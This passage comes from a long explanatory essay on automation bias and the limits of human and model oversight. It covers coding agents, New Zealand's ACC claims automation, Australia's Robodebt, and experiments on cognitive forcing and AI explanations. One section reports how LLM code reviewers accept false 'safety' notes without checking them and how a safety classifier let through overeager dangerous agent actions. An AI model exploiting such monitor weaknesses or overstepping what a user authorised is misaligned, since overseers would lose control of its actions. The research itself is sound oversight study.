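So far the developer has had the skill to check the agent's work but lacked the time or inclination. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the developer will also lose that skill, because "oversight degrades the overseer".

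In their account, someone using an agent is trying to finish a piece of work and is also supposed to guard against the agent's mistakes. The agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, the user gets less practice at the work and becomes worse at judging it.

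Bainbridge had said much of this about plant operators, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers of AI systems often use people's approval as a signal of quality when they train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would lead later users to check even less. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and do not show it happening in any agent now in use. Developers could also break the loop without making users more alert, by no longer treating quick approval as proof of good work.

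The claim about skills has better support. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library, a package of ready-made code. They found that using AI "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). On average, using AI did not make the developers significantly more efficient.

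Reviewers have to read and debug code. Because the researchers randomly assigned who used the AI, the result cannot be due to weaker programmers choosing to use it. In that respect, the result is stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study of skill loss among doctors.

But these developers failed to acquire a skill, whereas Mitchell and colleagues say that supervisors lose skills they already have. An engineer who has debugged programs for twenty years may keep that ability through several years of approving an agent's work. The experiments better fit Bainbridge's other worry, that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills their successors will never learn. They also tested people who used AI to help with a task, rather than people who watched an agent do all of it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newer users do, which gives some reason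 to doubt that supervision makes people steadily more passive, though it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. Some apply at the moment of decision. An interface can make users record their own view before they see the agent's, or ask them what an approval depends on. It can also ask for approval only for consequential actions and present related changes together. Employers can monitor how quickly people approve actions, plant known errors, have staff regularly work without AI, and schedule breaks and rotations. The last group concerns the job itself. The person who approves the work should be competent to judge it and should not gain from approving it.

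These remedies can conflict. An extra question at each prompt might help someone who sees three prompts a day, but someone who sees 100 would probably just click through it. Extra effort therefore makes sense only once there are fewer decisions to make. Separating the approver from the beneficiary is also hard when a developer uses an agent for her own task, because she wants the feature and is best placed to understand it. A colleague could approve the work instead, but colleagues at He's company were already short of time. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring staff is a form of surveillance, and that users may dislike interfaces that make them think.

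Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" for AI companies, where agents now write most of the code. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The audit would not change how staff do their daily work. Independent experts would choose a finished piece of work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student, to test whether they understood it. The staff could use AI to find their way around the code but not to produce answers. If they could not explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

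The auditors could examine only a sample. If a share p of all work would fail and the auditors choose n pieces at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting that a company no longer understands much of its own code, but it can easily miss a single change that nobody understood.

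Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to study their work more carefully because they might be audited. This effect is uncertain, since accountability improved students' performance in the cockpit experiments but not that of professional pilots. People can also understand a piece of work and still miss its faults. The students in the life-support simulation opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. But someone who cannot explain the code at all has little chance of catching a subtle error in it.

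### Can a second model do the checking?

A model does not get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But a model that checks another model's work may rely on information from other tools and give that information too much weight, as people do.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with language models that look for security flaws in computer code. Each model judged whether a function (a short section of a program) was safe or vulnerable. It also received notes from a static analyser, which examines code without running it. The researchers altered some of the notes to give either a false assurance that a vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked, or a false alarm that a repaired function lacked a check it contained. The models could have refuted either by reading the code.

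One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. But it correctly cleared more of the repaired functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%), apparently because an alarm led it to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. It disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms and 28% of its answers to false assurances.

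Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, which leaves a false alarm little room to change their verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards what the notes claimed, compared with true notes about the same code:

shift from assurances = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

shift from alarms = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

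asymmetry = shift from assurances − shift from alarms

The asymmetry would be zero if a model followed both kinds of false note equally. Across seven further models, the average shift was +0.11 for assurances and −0.06 for alarms. The asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. It was positive in six of the seven models, and the exception flagged almost every function.

When Liu and Gao told deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model had therefore accepted false assurances mostly because it did not verify them, although they might also be harder to refute, since showing that a check is missing means looking everywhere it could be. People in Skitka's imagined emergencies tended to follow whichever source called for action, while these models examined the calls for action and accepted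 the reassurances without verifying them.

Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on one set of functions, but on a new set the gain was small and could have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a note made no difference. Having the model check the notes in a separate step, then showing it which ones the code contradicted, worked better. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, a gain too small to rule out chance.

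These models judged isolated functions with notes that the researchers wrote to mislead them, so the percentages do not apply to the classifiers that supervise coding agents. But Anthropic describes a similar weakness in its own classifier. For most of the dangerous actions it missed, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic removes one source of false assurance by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, which judged overeager actions less well when it could read them.

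In the experiment with the testers, requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have blocked few additional dangerous commands. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only a handful of doubtful cases might do better than testers clicking through a long series, but the experiment did not examine that.

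Willison draws a different lesson from the remaining 11%. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm. This limit works whether or not anyone is paying attention, and Codex's sandbox already handles most actions this way. But someone has to configure each new thing the agent is allowed to do. Trębacz and colleagues found that the restrictions also frustrate people, some of whom respond by giving the agent full access.

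## Dividing the decision: New Zealand's accident claims and Australia's Robodebt

A sandbox limits the damage a coding agent can do even when its user isn't paying attention. Zerilli and colleagues want similar protection for decisions about benefits, borders and prison sentences. They argue that organisations should divide the work in a way that does not depend on people checking the machine.

They think that people evolved to be complacent and that nothing can change this. The experiments support a weaker claim, since an early failure or a good briefing reduced students' errors without eliminating them. An employer who depends on vigilance also has to keep renewing it.

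### Three ways to depend less on vigilance

Zerilli and colleagues give organisations three options for high-stakes decisions. They can use a plainly imperfect tool, automate only parts of the decision, or wait until the machine is better than a human expert.

An imperfect tool is worth having when it draws on information the person lacks. A program that predicts reoffending, for example, can find patterns in thousands of old cases, more than any judge could read. The judge and the program answer the same question from different evidence. The program's visible mistakes should also keep the judge alert, though the cockpit experiments cast some doubt on this. Zerilli and colleagues themselves recommend great caution, because the judge may start to defer to such a tool as it improves, without noticing the change.

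Automating part of a decision helps only if the automated part is reliable enough to run without supervision. At an airport, an electronic gate may check passports while officers question travellers and dogs search for drugs. If the gate sometimes accepts a forged passport and an officer has to monitor it between other tasks, she will probably neglect it, since competing work makes complacency worse. Dividing the decision makes the necessary reliability easier to achieve, because a machine that matches faces to passport photographs is much easier to perfect than one that decides who may enter the country.

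Zerilli and colleagues therefore favour combining the last two options in what they call a dynamic and complementary allocation of functions. If a decision has four parts and a machine is clearly better at one of them, the machine takes full charge of that part and the person ignores it. They set out six principles for designing such a system:

- **Division of labour:** it is clear which parts belong to the person and which to the machine.
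- **Complementarity:** each does what it does best, and people do not interfere with the machine's part. They may not even need to see its output.
- **Dynamism:** where both are competent, they can hand work back and forth, which also keeps the person in practice.
- **Co-evolution:** users can adapt the tool as their needs change.
- **Pragmatism:** the tool fits existing working habits, even old-fashioned ones.
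- **Context-sensitivity:** designers weigh the other principles differently for each decision.

Complementarity is the hardest approach for an organisation to adopt, because managers have to forbid their staff to correct a machine. Forbidding corrections can be right when the machine makes very few errors, as the earlier formula for supervision shows.

### A sprained ankle and a car crash

The main example in the paper is the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs New Zealand's no-fault injury insurance. Anyone hurt in an accident there, including visitors, can claim for treatment, and often for lost earnings, without proving that someone else was at fault. The corporation receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Until September 2018, staff processed every claim.

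Zerilli and colleagues wrote before the new system started, so they were judging a design. They describe three checkpoints. The system checks that the form is complete, sorts the accident into a category such as "fall" or "rugby accident", and then decides whether to accept the claim. A claim that fails at any checkpoint goes to a member of staff.

ACC's technical summary (2018) corrects part of this account. ACC uses the accident category only for statistics and injury prevention, and if the system cannot find one, a staff member fills it in without delaying the decision on cover. According to the summary, the models use logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. The designers rejected more complex machine learning because staff would have found its results hard to explain.

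Suppose a woman sprains her ankle playing netball and sees a physiotherapist the next day. Her form is complete, and the word "netball" gives the accident a category. The first of two statistical models then estimates the probability that ACC would accept the claim, based on 12 million earlier ones. It looks up a value for each feature of the claim and adds the values to get a score, s:

probability of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

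The diagnosis counts for more than all the other features combined. These include the delay in claiming, the place of the accident, the clinic's record of accepted claims, the patient's age and certain warning words in the description. If her values add up to 5.5 (an invented figure), the probability is 99.6%. In one of ACC's tests, a threshold of 97.73% let the system accept 90% of diagnoses, so she would have cover at once. If she had waited ten months to claim and the delay had taken 3 off her score, the probability would have fallen to 92.4% and the system would not have accepted the claim on this score alone.

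Suppose a man claims for several severe injuries and post-traumatic stress after a car crash. His form is complete too, and the crash is easy to categorise. The model scores each diagnosis separately, and one low score is enough to stop it from accepting the claim. If the post-traumatic stress scores far below the threshold, the claim goes straight to a member of staff. If it scores just below, a second model estimates how complex and costly the claim will be, using features such as the time he needs off work. The system then accepts cheap claims because checking them would not be worth the effort. His claim would be expensive, so a member of staff decides. In practice, a separate rule for mental injuries might send the claim to a specialist team before either model scored it.

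Severity alone does not exclude a claim from automated processing. The model estimates whether ACC would cover the injury, not how serious it is, so a claim for a badly broken leg might easily pass the first threshold.

The system cannot decline a claim. If it wrongly accepts one, ACC pays for treatment it did not owe, and if it wrongly holds one, the patient waits for a person to review it. Zerilli and colleagues admire this feature most, because the machine cannot deny an injured person help, and its mistakes do little harm and are mostly reversible.

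The design also gives staff a better job. If 96 of every 100 claims deserve acceptance and the system accepts 90 of them, staff review the remaining ten, of which six are good and four are bad. Staff who used to see one bad claim in 25 now see two in five, so they have reason to read each one. This arithmetic is simplified, since some claims go to specialists and ACC declines others only after new information arrives. But dividing the work this way can ease the attention problem that Bainbridge described.

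### What happened after 2018

In response to an information request, ACC (2022) released its internal reviews of the system's first two years. In the first year, the system accepted 1.18 million claims automatically. The share of claims that ACC approved within an hour of submission rose from under 20% to 65%.

Each week, staff checked about 650 claims that the system had accepted. By October 2019 they had checked 37,000 and found seven that ACC should have declined, or about one in 5,300. At that rate, roughly 220 of the first year's automatic acceptances were wrong. The error rate may be lower across all claims, because under an ACC procedure staff do this kind of check on claims that only just passed the threshold.

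Tests before the launch suggest a higher error rate. When set to accept 90% of diagnoses, the system would have accepted 115,558, of which ACC had later declined 409 (0.35%). Most of those declines followed new information that the model could not have had, but an expert who reviewed 329 such cases judged 119 to be real failures. If that share applied to all 409, the true error rate would be about 0.13%, nearly seven times the rate in the weekly checks. The comparison is rough because the expert's sample was not representative and ACC added safeguards, such as new warning words, including "yawn", for injuries that no outside force had caused.

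The weekly checkers may also have missed errors. Someone who checks 100 claims a week would find about one bad claim a year, and people stop looking carefully when errors are that rare. ACC no longer needed staff to supervise each acceptance, but the control problem may have moved to the weekly audit.

ACC based the share of claims the system could accept on staff workloads as well as the system's accuracy. It began by letting the system accept 70% of ordinary claims, but the rest overwhelmed the assessors, so within months it raised the share to 90%. During the 2020 lockdown the share went to 95%, then fell to 93% and rose again. The second review warned against lowering the probability threshold any further. In the launch tests, moving from 70% to 90% added 25,679 acceptances. ACC later declined 277 of these, or 1.1%, about seven times the 0.15% rate among claims accepted at the 70% setting,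 although the overall rate hardly changed.

These two reviews appear to contain the latest public error figures, although ACC now accepts far more claims than the checkers examined. ACC's *Annual report 2025* (2025) reports more than 2.1 million new claims for the year.

### Where the stakes remain

A system that never declines claims can still send them to a queue where a person may decline them. ACC must decide claims within a legal time limit, and it declines some because the time has run out. According to ACC, such cases rose from 2,227 among claims lodged in 2018 to 9,136 in 2025. The rise began before the automated system was introduced, and nothing published links the two, but the increase is a reason to monitor the queue.

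Staff may also treat a held claim as suspect. By the simplified arithmetic, a system that accepts 95 of every 100 claims would leave them four bad claims and one good one, and staff who refuse most of the claims they see could easily refuse the good one too.

Reversing a wrong acceptance depends on staff who are willing to do it. Finity's *External Review of Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025), commissioned by the government because injured people were taking longer to recover, reports that some interviewees described reluctance among front-line staff to question cover. The review's summary of causes lists lost focus and a failed reorganisation of case management, but not automatic acceptance. The review does criticise another automated tool, which assigned accepted claimants to recovery teams and often put them in the wrong kind of team. That tool could not refuse anyone either, but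 a patient in the wrong team may get help too late.

More recently, ACC has begun using AI to select claimants for staff to review. *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use* (Libatique) reports that over 10,000 long-term claimants have left the scheme and that advocates worry about how ACC selects cases. Staff still make the decision, but a review can end someone's support. For this tool, the dangerous mistake is a false alarm, and an official who gives too much weight to the tool's selection could harm the claimant.

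### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia built an automated system whose mistakes fell on the people least able to correct them. Unemployed people and students on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because their payment for each fortnight depended on what they had earned in it. The tax office held only annual figures from employers. From 2015 the welfare department compared these figures with the reported earnings on a much larger scale than before, and in 2016 it automated the process. The public called the scheme Robodebt.

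When the records did not match and the recipient did not resolve the discrepancy, the department spread the annual income evenly over the year, or over the dates the employer had given. It then recalculated every payment as if the person had earned that average each fortnight.

In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights to the end of June. She correctly reports no earnings. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

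Her annual income is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she earned nothing. On that figure her benefit should have been:

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight

The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,850. She owes nothing, and the tax figure and all her reports were accurate.

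Averaging could also hide a real debt. A man on the same benefit who earns A$200 every second fortnight, and never reports it, receives A$50 too much in each fortnight he works. His average is A$100 a fortnight, so the calculation shows no overpayment. The method gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but people on benefits are especially likely to have irregular earnings.

### Who had to find the evidence

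Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. They could ask employers for payroll records and treated averaging as a last resort. The automated system sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and debt notices went out without an officer examining each case.

Each letter asked the person to confirm or correct the figures online. People who never received the letter, or could not find payslips from years earlier, got debts based on the average. The department could have demanded the records from employers, but it left people to disprove debts it had not established. It added a 10% recovery fee to many debts and passed some to private collectors.

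Under the six principles, Robodebt had a division of labour but no complementarity. The machine was given the task of working out when someone had earned the money, which it could not do. The recipient had to find the evidence, with fewer powers than the department. Robodebt differed most sharply from New Zealand's system in how it handled missing information. In New Zealand, an incomplete claim goes to a member of staff, whereas Robodebt turned an incomplete answer into a debt.

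In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid, and stopped relying on averages alone. A judge later found that the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that ministers approved in 2015 did not mention that new legislation was needed. The commission found that the minister responsible, Scott Morrison, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. From 2017 a tribunal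 member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department continued to use averaging and did not appeal, which kept the rulings out of public view.

### Automation bias or unlawful policy?

The evidence mostly suggests that Robodebt's failures had causes other than automation bias. At the height of the scheme, there was often nobody in a position to assess the machine's output. Where staff did see what was happening, some recognised the error. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the head of the department in 2017 that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe, but she had no power to correct the problem.

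An alert officer with plenty of time to review every case would have seen that the woman reported nothing for six months and asked her former employer for the dates. Human checks would have prevented many false debts, and the Royal Commission considered removing people from the process an important cause of the harm. But where no payroll records survived, even the most careful officer would have had only an average, which did not prove a debt. After public criticism, the department brought staff back into the process, but they continued to apply averages, and those debts were unlawful too.

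Automation bias can make a decision unlawful in another way. In a 2019 talk to New Zealand lawyers, also titled *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli explained that an official who rubber-stamps an algorithm's result may be improperly delegating the decision or "fettering" their discretion, which means following a fixed policy when the law requires them to use their own judgement. The official could fix either fault by properly considering the case, but this would not have fixed Robodebt, because an averaged income is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

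The distinction affects the remedy. Training staff to resist a computer's suggestions would have done little to fix Robodebt while their managers required them to use the system. The department needed to act on the legal advice, publish its losses at the tribunal and let outsiders inspect the calculation. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework that would open the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts, and a body to audit those decisions.

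### Better than which human, and at what?

Robodebt would have failed the better-than-human test, since officers with payslips were far more accurate. Harder cases arise when a machine passes on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff get 4% of claims wrong whatever the type. A machine gets 1% wrong among common claims, which make up 95% of the total, and 21% wrong among the rest. Its overall error rate is:

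0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%

The machine makes half as many mistakes as the staff, but people with unusual claims are about five times as likely to suffer one.

Zerilli and colleagues have an answer, because they apply their test to each "domain or subdomain" of a decision. Common claims would go to the machine and unusual ones to staff. ACC does much the same by holding any claim whose diagnosis has fewer than 30 past claims. This works for groups that the designers know about and have enough data to test. But 30 claims is a small sample. Even if ACC had accepted all 30, the true share it should decline could still be nearly 10%, with 95% confidence. Some weaknesses also do not follow the categories in the database. Most of the wrong acceptances that ACC's checkers found involved an accident too slight to have caused the injury, which the models could not detect.

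Conditions also change after a machine has passed its test. By late 2019, ACC expected to have to adjust its rules to recognise claims for silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Its weekly checks are meant to reveal such changes, and an outside adviser set a limit of 30 wrong acceptances per 20,000 checks, beyond which ACC should rebuild the models. This safeguard is sensible as long as the checkers still pay attention.

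Comparing the system with humans raises a further problem when human decisions are also treated as the correct answers. According to ACC's *How we assess claims*, a claim's score is the probability that a member of staff would accept it. If staff had always been wrong about a certain injury, a model that copied them would appear accurate. ACC found no material difference in acceptance rates by sex or ethnicity, which is reassuring, but equal rates do not prove that the decisions were equally correct. There is convincing evidence that the system is faster than staff, but much less evidence about whether it is more accurate.

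Zerilli and colleagues also tend to treat "better than human" and "nearly perfect" as the same standard. They cite a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for legal experts. The program was still wrong a quarter of the time, so a person who caught only one in ten of its mistakes would improve the results, provided they wrongly changed fewer than about 3.3% of its correct predictions. For complacency to be harmless, a machine must therefore not only outperform humans but also make so few errors that a supervisor could add little.

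Staff who see only the hard claims may also forget what an ordinary one looks like, and new recruits may never learn. If ACC's system failed, its staff would face 40,000 to 50,000 new claims a week. Finity estimates that claims staff typically need six to twelve months to become competent, so ACC could not solve the problem quickly by hiring.

The authors would probably reply by proposing dynamism, which would return some easy claims to staff to keep them in practice. But they say that handing work back is safe only when the person and the machine are about equally good, and they recommend full automation when the machine is significantly better. The larger the gap between them, the more accuracy is lost on each practice case. They also judged that handing work back would not improve ACC's system. That judgement is reasonable for ordinary weeks, but it leaves out the value of having people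 who can take over. Since a wrong decision on a sprained ankle does little harm and staff can correct it, ACC could send them a small random share of the easy claims, with the machine's score hidden. Deciding these claims would keep staff in practice and give ACC an independent check on the machine.

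## Interventions tested on users: deciding first, explanations, nudges and planted errors

If ACC hid the machine's score from staff who decided a sample of easy claims, those staff would have to judge each claim themselves. But most organisations want their staff to see the machine's advice, which is why they bought it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let people see the advice and still think about it. In a commentary on medical AI, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) called watchfulness an unreliable safeguard and proposed design changes to support it.

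### Deciding before the AI answers

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes users think before they can accept the machine's answer. Doctors already used the idea without AI, for example in checklists and in pauses to rule out another diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it as a remedy for over-reliance on AI and believed they were the first to do so.

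The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a substitute that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals and recommended replacing a different one in the rest.

The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. Some participants had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they clicked a button, and some had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. Two other designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In a final condition, participants had no AI.

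| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it in meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of the system's complexity, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost because of the AI. It made no difference to accuracy over all the meals. Three of every 12 suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that when the suggestion was correct, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and about 67% with it. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was correct.

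At those rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. This threshold is rough, because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and may be due to chance. But in an office whose program misjudges 1% of invoices, making the clerk decide first may not reduce her total mistakes.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses an interface based on users' preferences may therefore choose the one that protects them least from the AI's errors.

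Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people more if they enjoyed mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers, including the substitute, from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient, by similar amounts.

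The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer deciding first to a 30-second wait. *AI Watchdog* (2026), however, cites a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

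Deciding first also failed in a trial that *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. By Neely's account, having to form a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve physicians' performance. In the final block, the group that did this scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

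The 13-point gap may be due to chance, since the groups were small and Neely gives no margin of error. The failure was also far more abrupt than most failures in practice. Still, deciding first might not help, because a physician who decides first learns when the AI disagrees but must still work out who is wrong. In the final block, physicians had poor evidence for working this out because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues. Those who started with a wrong answer may also have become surer of it when the AI agreed.

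### When the doctor's answer influences the AI

A doctor who answers first can also influence the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied the order in which doctor and AI gave their opinions. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its view with the physician's and comment on disagreements. For 27 physicians, the AI gave its opinion first. The other 43 answered first using their usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise those answers.

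Physicians who answered before consulting the AI scored 75% on average at first and 82% afterward, while those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the final scores was not significant, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%).

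Part of the reason may be that the AI was less independent when it went second. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Having doctors decide first so that they don't anchor on the AI may therefore lead the AI to anchor on their answers, and its agreement then adds little assurance.

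A hospital could avoid this by recording the doctor's answer where the AI cannot read it. The trial did not test that arrangement, so it can't show whether deciding first would do better with an independent AI. It also did not measure how often physicians rejected wrong advice, which cognitive forcing is meant to increase. The nearest measure is how scores for the diagnosis and next steps changed after physicians who had answered first consulted the AI. Scores rose in 36% of those cases and fell in 8%. A design that makes people follow a usually correct AI more readily will raise the average score, even if they also follow more of its mistakes.

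### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

The AI alone averaged 87% in that trial, slightly but not significantly more than either group of physicians who used it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone had found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people who worked with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39.

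The losses came in tasks where people made decisions. Results were significantly better in tasks where they created something, such as a text. When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong, while those who are worse at it than the machine often override it when it is right.

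Most of these experiments came before doctors and office workers began to use large language models, and later trials suggest that how people and AI work together matters. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring but found a gain of 7 to 10 points, which they credit to the structured comparison of views. However, only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, and physicians were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Some of the gain may therefore come from earlier practice with AI. Even with the structured comparison, the physicians did not outperform the AI.

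### Explanations and the cost of checking them

Vaccaro and her co-authors found that having the AI explain its answers made no clear difference. Many designers had expected explanations to be the main remedy, because a person who can see the machine's reasoning should notice when it is faulty. Buçinca and colleagues argue that this assumes people will read and assess each explanation, which takes effort. People seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent, so a wrong answer may be more persuasive with an explanation than without one.

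In their own experiment, people who saw explanations did very badly when the AI was wrong. But no group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations did more harm than the suggestions alone would have. Other experiments did make that comparison, and *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept even incorrect recommendations.

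Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves. In five experiments, 731 participants worked through mazes with help from a simulated AI. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze unaided. Checking a route drawn through a maze, for example, can be much quicker than finding one.

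On this account, people who ignore an explanation are often making a reasonable choice about their time. Suppose the program in the accounts office marks an invoice "pay" and explains that the supplier has a reliability score of 0.83. The clerk would have to go through the supplier's history to check the score, which would take longer than examining the invoice. If the program instead showed the delivery note next to the order, she could compare them in seconds and would notice at once if the note were missing. Microsoft (2024), in a review of about 50 papers on over-reliance, lists explanations designed to help users check the output among the methods that have helped.

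On this account, a fuller answer can also be safer than a partial one. In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, people relied less on incorrect answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the whole solution. But for much of what people now ask language models to do, no explanation makes the result easy to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies of over-reliance used multiple-choice questions with a right answer. Someone who asks for a market report, by contrast, may have to read all its sources to find out whether it is sound.

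### Three ways to present a diagnosis to radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested different formats of explanation on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, and typed the diagnosis without a list of options. One group had no AI help. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

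Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Those who saw only the answer scored 5.0 points higher and those who saw the list 2.5 points higher, but both gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when the AI was wrong.

Seeing GPT-4's reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting its mistakes. They followed about 30% of its wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw a bare answer, depending on whether the little explanation it gave was correct. The reasoning may instead have made them readier to accept correct diagnoses, of which they followed 91% to 94%, compared with 81% to 90% for the bare answer.

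GPT-4 also diagnosed more cases correctly when it had to write out its reasoning (80%) than when it gave a bare answer (75%) or a list of which only the first item was counted (65%). Some of the advantage may have come from this better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format could matter, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The experiment is good evidence that asking for the reasoning improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but not that it improved their supervision of GPT-4.

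The clearest warning is that radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the list in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, even though doctors are used to considering several diagnoses and a list might seem to encourage doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. However, the formats were not wrong on the same cases. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, compared with five and four for the other two formats, and the additional errors may have been harder to spot.

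### When it takes effort to correct the machine

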